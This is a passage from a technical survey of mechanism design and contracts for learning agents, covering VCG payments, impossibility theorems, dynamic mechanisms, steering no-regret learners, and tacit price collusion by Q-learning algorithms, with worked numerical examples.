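VCG payments can be expensive for the controller. Suppose it wants to buy a route through a network. The cheapest route has three links, which belong to different companies and cost 1 each, and the only other route costs 6. Without any one of the three links, the controller would have to use the other route. The remaining two links together cost 2, so it pays each company 6 − 2 = 4. In total it pays 12 for a route that costs 3.

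The controller can't simply bargain this down. In *Coalition Incentive Compatibility*, Green and Laffont (1979) recall their earlier proof that a mechanism which always chooses the best decision and makes truth-telling a dominant strategy must use Groves payments. The controller can then adjust only hᵢ, and raising hᵢ would mean charging companies whose links it doesn't use. Green and Laffont also prove that no choice of hᵢ stops groups of agents from manipulating the mechanism. In the task auction, if the company with a cost of 7 reports 9, the winner receives 9 instead of 7 and the two can share the difference. Learning agents might start doing something similar without any agreement.

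### Objectives other than total value

A controller that cares about its own spending can do better by sometimes refusing to buy. If the job is worth 10 to the warehouse and costs are uniform between 0 and 10, its best policy is to pay at most 5, however many robots compete. It then pays the robot with a cost of 4 5 instead of 7. But with three robots, all the costs exceed 5 one time in eight, and the job is then left undone even though some robot could do it for less than the 10 it is worth.

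Other objectives may be out of reach. If agents can have any values at all and at least three decisions are possible, a theorem by Kevin Roberts says that truth-telling can be a dominant strategy only if the controller maximises a sum of the form

c(a) + Σ wᵢvᵢ(a)

possibly over a limited set of decisions. The controller can therefore give some agents more weight than others, and c(a) lets it include preferences of its own. In this general setting, it can't choose the decision that is best for the worst-off agent, for example.

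The controller can choose from more rules when each agent's type is a single number, such as the value of winning. Nisan shows that any rule then gets agents to report truthfully if a winner would still win after reporting a higher value, provided that winners pay the lowest value they could have reported and still won, and losers pay nothing. Such a rule can maximise the lowest value that any agent receives.

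### Why payments are necessary

Without payments, a controller can do very little. Suppose three agents have to agree on one of the schedules A, B and C. The first agent ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. The controller chooses the schedule that a majority ranks first or, if there is none, uses a tie-break, which here selects A. The second agent likes A least, so it can gain by pretending that C is its favourite. C then has two of the three first places and wins, and the agent prefers C to A. Changing the tie-break doesn't help, because whichever schedule it selects, one agent ranks that schedule last and can gain by misreporting its favourite in the same way.

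Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if at least three options can win and agents can have any ranking of them, the only deterministic rule under which no agent ever gains by lying is dictatorship, where one agent always gets its favourite. If payments were possible, the controller could charge an agent for the harm its report does to the others, but it would need more than rankings to tell how large that harm is.

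The theorem doesn't apply to a choice between two options, where voters can't gain by lying under majority vote. Garrido-Merchán applies it to training a language model on the preferences of several annotators. An annotator who knows how the developer combines the answers may be able to shift the result by misreporting.

### Why the payments don't balance

VCG payments usually don't add up to the cost of the decision. Suppose two companies consider building a charging station that costs 10, and each values it at 8. Each pays the cost minus the other's value, 10 − 8 = 2. The controller therefore collects 4 and must cover the remaining 6.

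One might hope to fix this with a cleverer choice of hᵢ, but there isn't one. Let W(v₁, v₂) be the value of the best decision after subtracting the cost, so it is v₁ + v₂ − 10 if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Under any Groves mechanism, the companies' payoffs are W − h₁ and W − h₂. If their payments exactly cover the cost, the payoffs must add up to W, and therefore

W(v₁, v₂) = h₁(v₂) + h₂(v₁)

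This would make W(8, 8) + W(4, 4) equal to W(8, 4) + W(4, 8), because both sums have the same four terms. But the first is 6 + 0 = 6 and the second is 2 + 2 = 4. Returning a surplus to the agents fails for a similar reason, because agents who expect a share have an incentive to change their reports.

In 1979 Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet got around the problem by requiring only that truth-telling be best for each agent on average over the types that the other agents might have. The payments then balance and the decision is still the best one. However, agents need correct beliefs about the distribution of types and have to expect the others to be truthful. Some agents would also prefer not to take part once they know their own type, so the controller has to be able to compel them.

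If everyone can refuse, the problem gets worse as the group grows. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites a proof that the chance of funding a shared project can fall to zero as the number of agents increases, even when they all know that everyone could gain from it. The Academy suggests that this may partly explain why French villages, which required unanimity, drained marshes and enclosed open fields much later than English villages, which didn't.

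### Trade between two agents

The same difficulty explains why the piano's seller and buyer miss some worthwhile trades. Suppose the piano is worth 0.4 to the seller and 0.7 to the buyer. For the buyer to have no reason to lie, he must pay the lowest valuation he could report and still get the piano, which is 0.4. At a higher price, he could gain by understating his valuation. By the same reasoning, the seller must receive 0.7. Somebody else has to contribute the difference of 0.3, which is the whole gain from the trade. If valuations are uniform between 0 and 1, this subsidy averages 1/6.

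Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983) that an outside subsidy is still needed even if truth-telling only has to be best on average. In any mechanism that makes every worthwhile trade happen, a trader's expected payoff is the same as with the payments above, plus a constant. The constant can't be negative, or traders who hardly ever trade would refuse to take part, so the mechanism must still pay out more than it takes in.

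The impossibility result does not show how much trade is lost. With uniform valuations, the equilibrium described earlier captures about 84 per cent of the possible gains, and no mechanism without a subsidy captures more. But the same rules have infinitely many other equilibria, and in the worst of them the traders gain nothing. A fixed price of 1/2, which each trader can only accept or reject, captures 75 per cent and makes truth-telling a dominant strategy. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, proves that a fixed price can capture at least half of the possible gains whenever the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value.

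The theorem also assumes that a trader's wealth doesn't affect what they would pay. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) shows that trade can be efficient if richer people would pay more for the good. The efficiency loss also shrinks as more buyers and sellers join a market. But with only two agents, a controller that gives a resource to the wrong one can't rely on resale to correct the mistake.

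Another option is to give up dominant strategies. In *A Systematic Approach to Mechanism Design with Stochastic Dynamic Stability* (Garjani, Shokri and Kebriaei, 2026), agents request amounts of shared resources and propose prices for them. The resulting game has only one equilibrium, where the allocation is optimal, the payments add up to zero and no agent would rather have stayed out. This result requires each extra unit of a resource to be worth less to an agent than the one before. Each agent's best request and price depend on what the others submit, so the agents have to find the equilibrium by repeated adjustment. The convergence proof assumes that agents follow a given procedure, which is a stronger assumption than that they want a high payoff.

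### The cost of computing the best decision

VCG payments work only if the controller finds the best decision. For many problems, such as allocating large numbers of items that agents want in combinations, this is NP-hard. If the controller uses a fast approximation and keeps the payment formula, truth-telling may no longer be an agent's best choice.

Suppose the controller of the shared machine serves the highest bid first. It gives both hours to the third company, which bid 9, and the total is 9 instead of 11. The first company gets nothing and pays nothing. If it bids 10 instead of 6, it gets the morning and the second company gets the afternoon. The first company then pays 9 − 5 = 4 under the VCG formula for an hour worth 6, so lying earns it 2. It gains by correcting the algorithm's mistake. If several companies try this at once, the result is hard to predict.

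In this case, the controller can restore truth-telling by charging each winner the lowest bid that would still have won. The third company then pays 6, the first no longer gains by bidding above 9, and the total stays at 9. This solution relies on each type being a single number. *Understanding Incentives* (2013) covers more complex types for a controller that knows their distribution. It turns an approximation algorithm for a related problem into a mechanism by sampling possible types and solving a linear program.

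### Agents that come and go

Many controllers make a series of decisions, which lets agents lie about timing as well. *An MDP-Based Approach to Online Mechanism Design* (Parkes and Singh, 2003) uses the example of a coffee house that allocates a few wireless channels to its customers. A customer's type consists of an arrival time, a departure time and a value for each possible connection. The paper models the coffee house's problem as an MDP. The state records all the reports and decisions so far, the action is the next decision, and the reward is the value that decision gives the customers. The transition probabilities include the chance that new customers arrive.

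The coffee house follows the optimal policy for this MDP. Each customer pays its reported value for the connection it gets, minus the amount by which its arrival raised the expected total value of the system. A truthful customer's payoff therefore equals the value it adds, as in the VCG mechanism.

The policy must be able to postpone decisions. Suppose the coffee house always assigns a channel at once, although it would sometimes do better to wait and see who else arrives. A patient customer could then gain by pretending to arrive later. If the policy can wait, the optimal policy already does so whenever it is worthwhile, so the customer gains nothing by pretending.

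The coffee house's model of arrivals and values must also be right, which it won't be if other customers lie. Truth-telling is therefore not a dominant strategy. It is the best choice for a customer who maximises expected payoff, knows the same probabilities as the coffee house, and expects the others to be truthful. In other settings, an agent may also lose by taking part. For example, a robot that blocks others when it arrives in a corridor can lower the expected total, and the mechanism would then charge it more than it gains.

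### Agents whose information changes

An agent that stays may learn something new in every period. A company that rents a machine, for instance, finds out how useful the machine is only by using it, so a single report at the start isn't enough. Bergemann and Välimäki (2010), in *The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism*, have every agent report its current information in each period. The controller chooses the action a that is best for everyone in the long run and charges agent i

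pᵢ = W₋ᵢ(now) − [Σ vⱼ(a) + γW₋ᵢ(next | a)]

Here W₋ᵢ is the highest total value that the others could expect without agent i, γ is the discount factor, and the sum again leaves out agent i. The payment equals the harm that the agent's presence in this period does to the others, now and later.

To see why truth-telling is best, suppose that from the next period on the agent will receive what it adds to the total, W − W₋ᵢ, where W includes everyone. Its payoff from a report that leads to action a is

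vᵢ(a) − pᵢ + γ[W(next | a) − W₋ᵢ(next | a)]

When we substitute pᵢ, the two terms with W₋ᵢ(next | a) cancel. This leaves the long-run value of action a to everyone, minus W₋ᵢ(now), which the agent can't affect. The controller chooses a to maximise that value given the reports, so the agent can't do better than to report truthfully.

Bergemann and Välimäki illustrate the rule with jobs that share a facility, which can do one job per period. Suppose the jobs are worth 10, 6 and 2 to their owners and γ is 0.9. The best order puts the most valuable job first. Without that job, the other two would be worth 6 + 0.9 × 2 = 7.8. With it, they start one period later and are worth 0.9 × 7.8 = 7.02, so its owner pays the difference of 0.78. The owner would have paid 6 in an auction for a single slot, but pays less here because the other jobs are only delayed.

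In this mechanism, an agent doesn't need to know the others' current information, but it has to expect them to report truthfully in the future. It must look ahead correctly, because today's report affects all later decisions. Everyone has to use the same discount factor and know the probabilities with which each agent's information changes, and one agent's information must not depend on another's. Under these conditions, nobody gains by leaving, and the controller never runs a deficit. The controller also doesn't have to commit to future payments, because a policy that maximises total value stays optimal as time passes, whereas a controller that wants revenue would often be tempted to change its plan later.

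For such objectives, *Automated Design of Affine Maximizer Mechanisms in Dynamic Settings* (2024) searches among mechanisms that maximise the kind of weighted sum in Roberts's theorem. Agents report their reward functions, and the mechanism takes all the actions in the MDP, so there are no hidden actions.

Parkes and Singh acknowledge that the MDP usually has too many states to solve exactly. The controller then has to use an approximate policy, and an agent that can see a better decision may again gain by misreporting.

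## What changes when the agent is a learner?

The contracts and mechanisms described so far rely on an agent that works out its best response to the rules. A learner has to find that response by trial and error, which may take a long time or fail.

A small error in a contract can matter a lot even when the agent calculates perfectly. Ai, Simchi-Levi and Zhong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Online Contract Design with Unrestricted Bounded Contracts*, note that the controller's profit can jump when a payment changes slightly, because the agent switches to another action. In the earlier example, where the agent either works at a cost of 10 or shirks, a bonus of 25 for success left the controller with 60. If the bonus is 24.90, the agent shirks and the controller keeps about 30.

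A bonus slightly above 25 is also risky when the agent is a learner. At 26, working earns the agent on average only 0.4 more per round than shirking, and its pay varies by chance far more than that. If it sees only the pay for the action it took, it needs about 6,800 trials of each action before the difference is twice its standard error. At a bonus of 30, the difference is 2, and 360 trials of each are enough. The higher bonus costs the controller an extra 3.20 per round once the agent works, but the agent starts working much sooner.

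### Slow responses and long memories

Suppose a learning agent keeps a running total of what each action would have earned it and picks the action with the highest total. For the first 1,000 rounds the controller pays no bonus, so the total for working falls to −10,000 while the total for shirking stays at 0. The controller then offers a bonus of 30. Working is now the agent's best response and earns 2 more per round than shirking, but the agent keeps shirking for another 5,000 rounds because the total for working takes that long to catch up.

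Many standard learning methods behave roughly like this. Durmann and Kleber (2026), in *Mean-based algorithms*, study learners that rarely choose an action whose average reward so far is clearly lower than another's. If the gap is more than γ, a mean-based learner chooses the action with the lower average with probability at most γ, and γ shrinks towards zero over time. Versions of several common algorithms have this property. One is multiplicative weights, which makes an action exponentially more likely as its total reward grows. Durmann and Kleber prove that if the learner sees only the rewards of its own choices, γ can't shrink faster than about 1/√t after t rounds. A hundred times more experience therefore lets it detect differences that are at best ten times smaller.

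A long memory also makes a learner's preferences hard to measure. A controller can't find out how much an agent dislikes an action by raising the payment for it until the agent switches, because the agent's choice reflects earlier payments as well as the current one (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*).

### Regret and swap regret

Theorists usually describe a learner by a guarantee on its results, which covers many algorithms at once. Let u_t(a) be what action a would have earned in round t, and let a_t be the action the learner took. Its regret after T rounds compares it with the best fixed action:

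Regret = max over a of Σ [u_t(a) − u_t(a_t)]

A no-regret learner's average regret, Regret/T, goes to zero whatever the controller does. Swap regret compares the learner with a version of itself that replaces each action by another wherever it occurs:

Swap regret = max over d of Σ [u_t(d(a_t)) − u_t(a_t)]

Here d is a replacement rule, such as "shirk in every round where you worked, and change nothing else". A no-swap-regret learner's average swap regret goes to zero. This guarantee is stronger than no-regret, because always playing one fixed action is also a replacement rule. A mean-based learner can be a no-regret learner, but a controller can still make its swap regret large.

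### Paying first and then stopping

*Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) shows how a controller can profit from the agent's learning. In the paper's main example, the agent chooses among three actions. With the paper's amounts multiplied by 60, a success is worth 60 to the controller and a failure is worth nothing.

| Action | Cost to the agent | Chance of success | Agent's gain at a bonus of 40 | Agent's gain without a bonus |
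|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate effort | 10 | 1/2 | 10 | −10 |
| High effort | 30 | 1 | 10 | −30 |

With a fixed contract, the controller can get moderate effort for a bonus of 20 or high effort for a bonus of 40. Either way it keeps 20 per round, or 24,000 over 1,200 rounds.

Now suppose the agent is a mean-based learner. The controller offers slightly more than 40 for the first 600 rounds and nothing afterwards:

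1. In the first 600 rounds the agent chooses high effort. The controller keeps 20 per round, or 12,000. The agent's running totals for moderate and high effort both reach about 6,000.
2. When the bonus stops, the total for high effort falls by 30 per round and the total for moderate effort by only 10. The agent drops to moderate effort almost at once.
3. The total for moderate effort stays above the total for idling, which is 0, for another 600 rounds. During that time the agent works for nothing, and the controller earns 30 per round, or 18,000.

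The controller gets 30,000, a quarter more than under the best fixed contract. The agent gains 6,000 in the first half and loses it in the second. Its regret is about zero, since no fixed action would have earned it more than 0 over the whole job. Its swap regret is 6,000, because it would have saved that much by idling every time it instead chose moderate effort.

The bonus averages 20 over the whole job. A fixed bonus of 20 would get the controller only moderate effort, but paying it all at the start gets high effort half the time. Guruganesh and colleagues call this a free-fall contract because the agent falls through its list of actions after the bonus stops. They prove that the best sequence of linear contracts against a mean-based learner is a free-fall contract. One step in the proof shows that while the agent keeps choosing the same action, only the average payment matters, so the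 controller gains nothing by varying the payment.

The same step shows why the trick fails when there are only two actions, since the agent has no intermediate action to fall to. In the work-or-shirk example, the controller could offer a bonus of 50 for half the rounds and then nothing. Working gains 10 per round on shirking in the first half and loses 10 per round in the second, so the agent works until the end. The bonus averages 25 and the controller keeps an average of 60 per round, exactly as with a fixed bonus of 25. If the controller stops paying earlier, the agent starts to shirk before the end, and the controller gets a mixture of 60 and 40.

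With more complicated contracts, the best sequence may not be a free fall. Guruganesh and colleagues found a case with four actions and four outcomes where no free-fall contract earns more than 0.753 per round, but another sequence earns 0.764. The best strategy can also be hard to find. *A Controllability Perspective on Steering Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Learners in Games* (Zhang, Du and Dong, 2026) cites a proof that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can find a nearly optimal strategy against a learner that uses multiplicative weights in every game.

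### When both sides gain

The agent doesn't always lose. Suppose success is worth 100, and the agent's three actions succeed with probability 1/4, 1/2 and 1, at costs of 0, 15 and 55. The most expensive action creates the most value, 100 − 55 = 45 per round. But to induce that action with a fixed contract, the controller must pay a bonus of 80 for success, which leaves it with 20. The controller does better by paying nothing and keeping the 25 that the free action produces, in which case the agent earns nothing.

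Against a mean-based learner, the controller can offer slightly more than 80 for three quarters of the rounds and then offer nothing. The agent takes the most expensive action while the bonus lasts and the middle one afterwards. The controller averages ¾ × 20 + ¼ × 50 = 27.5, and the agent averages ¾ × 25 − ¼ × 15 = 15. The controller is willing to pay for high effort because it gets part of the money back later as unpaid work. If it kept paying nothing for longer, the agent would switch to the free action, which produces only 25 and would lower the controller's average, so the controller ends the unpaid phase while the agent is still well ahead.

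Guruganesh and colleagues construct jobs with n actions in which the total gain rises by a factor proportional to n, and the agent's own gain rises by a factor that grows with log n. In such jobs, an agent that switched to a no-swap-regret algorithm would earn less, because it would be harder to exploit and the controller would go back to the less generous fixed contract.

The extra profit depends on the controller knowing when the job ends. If the job in the first example ran for 1,800 rounds instead of 1,200, the agent would idle for the last 600, and the controller's average would fall to 16.7, below the 20 it could have had from a fixed contract. Restarting the agent would be expensive, because its total for high effort is now 12,000 below its total for moderate effort. Even a bonus of 60, the whole value of a success, would take 1,200 rounds to close that gap. Guruganesh and colleagues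 prove that if the range of possible end dates is wide enough, the controller can't keep any percentage advantage over the best fixed contract, however small. The extra profit comes from using up the agent's good record of past payments, which the controller can't do indefinitely.

### What a controller can secure

A controller that has no wish to exploit the agent still needs to know how much it loses because the agent is learning. Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, compare its average payoff with U*, the most it could get from an agent that always best responds. If the agent's regret after T rounds is at most Reg(T), the controller can secure at least

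U* − O(√(Reg(T)/T))

where O(·) hides a constant that depends on the problem. It can do so with one fixed contract, knowing only the bound on the agent's regret and not the algorithm.

The work-or-shirk example shows where the square root comes from. Suppose the agent's average regret is at most δ, and the controller sets the bonus so that working beats shirking by a margin of m per round. The agent can then shirk in at most a share δ/m of the rounds, and each of those costs the controller roughly 30. The margin itself costs 2m per round in higher pay. The total loss is therefore about

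2m + 30δ/m

which is smallest at m = √(15δ), where it equals 4√(15δ). If δ is 0.15, the best margin is 1.5, the bonus is 28.75, and the controller loses about 6 of its 60. If δ falls to a hundredth of that, the loss falls only to a tenth. Lin and Chen prove that in some problems no strategy can guarantee more than this square-root bound allows. The hidden constant gets large when no contract can make one of the actions clearly better than the others, because a wide margin is then impossible or expensive.

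Against a no-swap-regret learner, the controller also faces a ceiling. If the learner's swap regret is at most SReg(T), the controller's average payoff is at most

U* + O(SReg(T)/T)

even if it knows the algorithm and changes the contract every round. The argument runs as follows:

1. Sort the rounds by the action the agent took.
2. Within each group, the agent would have gained almost nothing by switching to any other single action. Its action was therefore nearly a best response to the group's average contract.
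3. Expected payments are linear in the contract, so the controller earned as much in that group as if it had offered the average contract every time.
4. Offering a contract to an agent that best responds earns at most U*. The controller's average over all the groups therefore can't be much higher than U*.

In the free-fall example, the average bonus across the rounds with moderate effort is zero. Moderate effort is a poor response to a zero bonus, so a no-swap-regret learner would soon have stopped making that effort.

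This protection is limited because Lin and Chen's ceiling applies only when the agent has no private information. They note that in auctions a controller can sometimes exploit even a no-swap-regret bidder. Low swap regret also takes longer to achieve than low ordinary regret. For a learner that sees only its own rewards, the standard bound on ordinary regret grows with the square root of the number of actions, while the bound they give for swap regret grows linearly with that number.

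In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, an ordinary no-regret guarantee is enough to limit exploitation, because the opponent's total gain can't exceed the learner's regret. *No Coin Left Behind* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) shows that an opponent who knows the algorithm can often gain about that much. If the learner adjusts slowly, the opponent gains while the learner is still trying bad actions. If the learner adjusts quickly, the opponent can get it to switch back and forth between actions. Over T rounds, the learner does best with a step size proportional to 1/√T, which limits its total loss to around √T, so its average loss per round approaches zero as T grows. Contracts aren't zero-sum, because the agent's effort creates value, which is why a mean-based agent under contract can lose a constant amount per round.

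### Steering learners to a chosen equilibrium

With several learners, the controller may want to move them from one equilibrium to another. Suppose two agents each choose A or B in every round. Each earns 1 if both choose B, 0.6 if both choose A, and 0 if they differ. The controller prefers that both choose A. Both choosing A and both choosing B are equilibria, and learners that start near B will usually stay there.

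In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2026) study a mediator that watches the agents and can pay them but never fine them. When an agent chooses A in this game, their rule pays it a small amount α if the other agent also chooses A, and 1 + α if the other doesn't.

| | Other agent chooses A | Other agent chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for B | 0 | 1 |
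| Reward for A before payment | 0.6 | 0 |
| Payment for A | α | 1 + α |
| Reward for A after payment | 0.6 + α | 1 + α |

A is now better than B by at least α whatever the other agent does, so a no-regret learner must choose A nearly all the time. The large payment protects an agent against the other agent's choice. Once both agents have learned to choose A, neither receives that payment, and the mediator pays only α.

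Choosing α involves the same trade-off as choosing the margin in a bonus. An agent with average regret δ chooses B in at most a share δ/α of the rounds, and the mediator pays each agent at most about α + δ/α per round on average. Setting α = √δ keeps both the share and the payment small. For learners whose total regret grows like √T, δ is 0.0001 after 100 million rounds. If the mediator sets α to 0.01, the agents choose A at least 99 per cent of the time for an average payment of at most 0.02. The average payment falls like T^(−1/4) as the number of rounds T grows.

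The total is another matter: 0.02 per round over 100 million rounds is 2 million per agent. Zhang, Farina and colleagues prove that a mediator can't guarantee success with a total budget that stays fixed however long the game lasts. Suppose it has 100 to spend in the game above:

1. When both agents choose B, each earns 1, and an agent that moved to A alone would earn 0. Only a payment of more than 1 for moving can upset this equilibrium.
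2. Suppose the agents stay at B whenever the payments on offer leave it an equilibrium. Otherwise, one of them moves and collects the payment.
3. The mediator can afford this fewer than 100 times. If there is a limit on the payment in any one round, the regret from those rounds is limited too, so average regret still goes to zero.
4. The agents are therefore no-regret learners, yet they choose B in all but a fixed number of rounds.

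The proof doesn't imply that all learners would resist in this way. A particular algorithm might settle at A after a short period of payments and stay there when they stop. But a mediator that knows only that the agents have low regret can't assume that this will happen.

The target also has to be an equilibrium. Otherwise some agent would gain by leaving it, and the mediator would have to pay that agent a fixed amount every round. If the equilibrium requires agents to randomise, payments alone may not be enough, and the mediator also has to recommend actions.

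Games with several moves are harder for the mediator if it sees only what happened and not what the agents would have done elsewhere in the game. Zhang, Farina and colleagues describe a hunt with n players where the mediator can safely offer its payment only at points that the players rarely reach, so the payment has to be more than n/2 times the largest ordinary reward. This means no fixed cap on the payment per round is enough for all such games, but a slowly rising cap is.

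A controller that can't pay learners may still be able to steer them if it is a player in the same game. Zhang, Du and Dong prove when such a controller can bring a single learner to any mix of actions that gives each of the learner's actions some probability. The controller needs a way of playing that makes all the learner's actions equally good, such as choosing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. It also needs enough different actions to shift the learner's rewards in every direction. The result assumes the controller knows the learner's rewards and algorithm, which is a much stronger assumption than knowing a bound on the learner's regret.

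### Steering when the game is unknown

The mediator's payment rule above requires knowing the agents' rewards, because it depends on which outcomes are equilibria. Zhang, Chen and colleagues have the controller first learn the rewards from the agents' choices. In each round, the controller lowers the payment for the action the agent just chose and raises the payments for the others. If the agent's reward for one action is 0.4 higher, the average payment for the other action settles at 0.4 more, which makes the agent indifferent. The difference in average payments therefore reveals the difference in rewards. The method works for any no-regret learner, because it uses the whole history of choices rather than the moment the agent switches.

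The number of rounds the controller needs grows with 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error takes four times as many rounds. When the controller then steers the agents, it must add at least 2ε to its payments in case it has underestimated how much an agent would gain by deviating.

*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) extends this to games with several moves in which the mediator sees only each round's final outcome and the decision points the players reached. The algorithm alternates between learning the agents' rewards, computing the mediator's preferred equilibrium, and steering the agents towards it. With high probability, over T rounds, the gap between actual play and the target shrinks roughly like T^(−1/4) and the average payment roughly like T^(−1/8). This settles a question that Zhang, Farina and colleagues had left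 open.

These rates are slow. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and we ignore constants, after 100 million rounds the gap would be about 0.01 and the average payment would still be about 0.1. The constants can also be enormous. For games with a single move, Yorulmaz and Başar reduce the learning time so that it grows in proportion to the number of possible action combinations, but that number is ten billion for ten agents with ten actions each.

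They also assume that an agent learns separately in each context. The mediator labels every round with a context, and an agent that sees a new label starts learning with no memory of rewards under other labels. This assumes away the problem of long memories. The assumption is reasonable for an agent that keeps a separate table of rewards for each label, but an agent that uses one neural network for all labels would probably carry over habits from one context to the next.

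An agent that doesn't yet know its own rewards adds further noise. In *When the Agent Learns Too*, Dogan, Shen and Aswani (2023) consider a utility company that pays another firm to reserve battery storage for the grid. The utility sees how much storage the firm reserves but not what the firm earns from it, which the firm itself is still learning. When the firm experiments or makes a mistake, the utility loses money and gets misleading evidence about what the firm wants. Dogan and colleagues prove that the utility's average loss compared with a fully informed controller still goes to zero, provided the firm's mistakes become rare enough over time.

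## Can learning agents collude against a well-designed mechanism?

Proofs that a mechanism works usually show that no agent gains by changing its behaviour alone, but they rarely cover several agents changing together. The companies that could manipulate the task auction had to agree on a lie and share the proceeds, and competition law targets such agreements. Learning agents might get the same result without any agreement, which economists call tacit collusion, because each agent repeats whatever has earned it the most.

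### Sellers that learn to charge high prices

Many controllers rely on competition between sellers to keep prices low. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether this works when programs set prices. Two programs sold similar products that cost 1 per unit to make. In every period, each program chose one of 15 prices, and buyers could buy either product or neither. If the sellers competed only once, the equilibrium price would be about 1.47. A monopolist who owned both products would charge about 1.93.

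The programs used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. A Q-learner keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) of the discounted reward from taking action a in state s. After each action, it updates one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, γ is the discount factor and α is the weight on new information. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. The learner usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but it sometimes explores by choosing at random, and does so less often over time. In this experiment, the state was the pair of prices from the previous period, so each table had 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries. The programs couldn't communicate and had no information about demand.

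Calvano and colleagues measured profit gain on a scale from 0 per cent (the competitive profit) to 100 per cent (the monopoly profit). It averaged 85 per cent over 1,000 sessions in their main case and stayed between 70 and 90 per cent across 10,000 combinations of learning and exploration rates. It fell to 64 per cent with three sellers and 56 per cent with four.

To find out why neither seller cut its price, they forced one seller in a trained pair to undercut the other for a single period. When both had been charging 1.78, the other seller responded by cutting its price by about 13 per cent, to roughly 1.54. Prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven periods. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the seller that had undercut lost more in this price war than it had gained. The profit gain also dropped to 16 per cent when the sellers gave little weight to future profits, as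 expected if the threat of a price war had been keeping prices high.

### Bidders that learn to bid low

Learning agents can also reduce an auctioneer's revenue. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) had two Q-learners bid repeatedly for an item worth 1 to each of them. Bids ranged from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. The learners kept no record of past bids, so they couldn't learn to punish each other. In a single auction, the only equilibrium is for both to bid 0.95, whether the winner pays its own bid (a first-price auction) or the other bidder's (a second-price auction). After a million rounds, the second-price auction earned 0.95 per item and the first-price auction only 0.24.

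The low bids come from a cycle:

1. Both learners bid 0.30. Each wins half the time and earns 0.70/2 = 0.35 on average.
2. One of them tries 0.35, wins every time and earns 0.65. The other now earns nothing, so it tries different bids until it also reaches 0.35.
3. Each now earns only 0.65/2 = 0.325. Their estimates for 0.30 still partly reflect the time when both were bidding 0.30, so that bid looks better again.
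4. Both return to 0.30, or to an even lower bid if they happen to try one at the same time.

In a first-price auction, a learner that wins with a high bid finds that it earns more by bidding just above its rival. In a second-price auction, it gains nothing by lowering its bid, because the rival's bid sets the price. To test whether this difference explains the low bids in first-price auctions, Banchio and Skrzypacz gave the learners an artificial tendency to try low bids. Second-price bids then also fell below the competitive level.

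Announcing the winning bid breaks the cycle if the learners use the information. Each learner can then work out what every possible bid would have earned and update its estimates for all of them. Against a rival bidding 0.35, a bid of 0.30 would have earned nothing, so the learner immediately lowers its estimate for 0.30 and has no reason to return to it. In 500 simulations with this feedback, bids rose almost to the competitive level. Google began giving bidders similar information in 2019, when it moved its display advertising auctions from second-price to first-price.

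Later work suggests that the gap between the two formats depends on which algorithms bid and how they are set up. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) finds that the low bids depended on the learners' initial estimates, which Banchio and Skrzypacz had set very high. Revenue also rose when the bidders used different settings. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) finds that the format hardly mattered for Q-learners, while the number of bidders mattered more. Second-price auctions earned more with contextual bandits, which learn the best action for each situation without planning ahead. First-price auctions earned more with programs that pace their spending. An auctioneer would therefore need to know which algorithms will bid before choosing a format on these grounds.

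### Threats or failed learning?

Many economists reserve the word "collusion" for high prices that sellers sustain by punishing anyone who undercuts. If prices are high without that threat, the sellers may just have failed to find a better strategy. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) repeated the pricing experiment with 1,024 pairs of Q-learners and reproduced the high prices and the price war after a forced price cut. They then switched learning off and examined what the sellers had learned.

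When they forced a seller to raise its price to the monopoly level, its rival also responded with a price cut in 960 of the 1,024 pairs. This is an odd way to enforce high prices, although theory doesn't rule it out. They also matched each seller with a scripted rival that charged a high price until the seller undercut it, then competed forever. Within four periods, 77 per cent of the sellers had undercut it. They then calculated each seller's best possible plan against its trained partner. On average, this plan would have raised the seller's discounted profit by 17.5 per cent.

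Calvano and colleagues found that about half of their sessions ended in an equilibrium, with very small losses in the rest. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think their own results differ because the earlier check, as they read it, covered only a single price change followed by a return to the old strategy. A one-period undercut was unprofitable in 92 per cent of their own pairs too. The profitable deviations take the rival's reaction into account and may continue beyond one period. Longer training seems to reduce the problem, since the possible improvement was 10.4 per cent in five pairs that they trained until their behaviour was stable.

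The evidence now suggests that these Q-learners' prices stay high mainly because the sellers stop exploring before they find a better strategy. Retaliation does make a simple undercut unprofitable, but it is not the main reason the high prices last. Each seller has also adapted to one particular partner. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired sellers from different training runs, prices fell from 67 per cent of the way between the competitive and monopoly levels to 13 per cent.

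Sellers can reach high prices even without reacting to each other. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows this for sellers that estimate demand with a wrong model and then choose the price that would be best if the model were right. Suppose a seller with no costs sells 10 − 2p + r units when it charges p and its rival charges r. The competitive price is 3.33. If the two prices have always moved together, the seller's recorded sales will fit 10 − p, which makes demand look less sensitive to its price than it is. The seller then charges 5, the monopoly price.

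Buyers pay the high price whether or not the sellers are threatening each other, though the difference matters for the law and for the choice of remedy.

### Slow learning and the choice of algorithm

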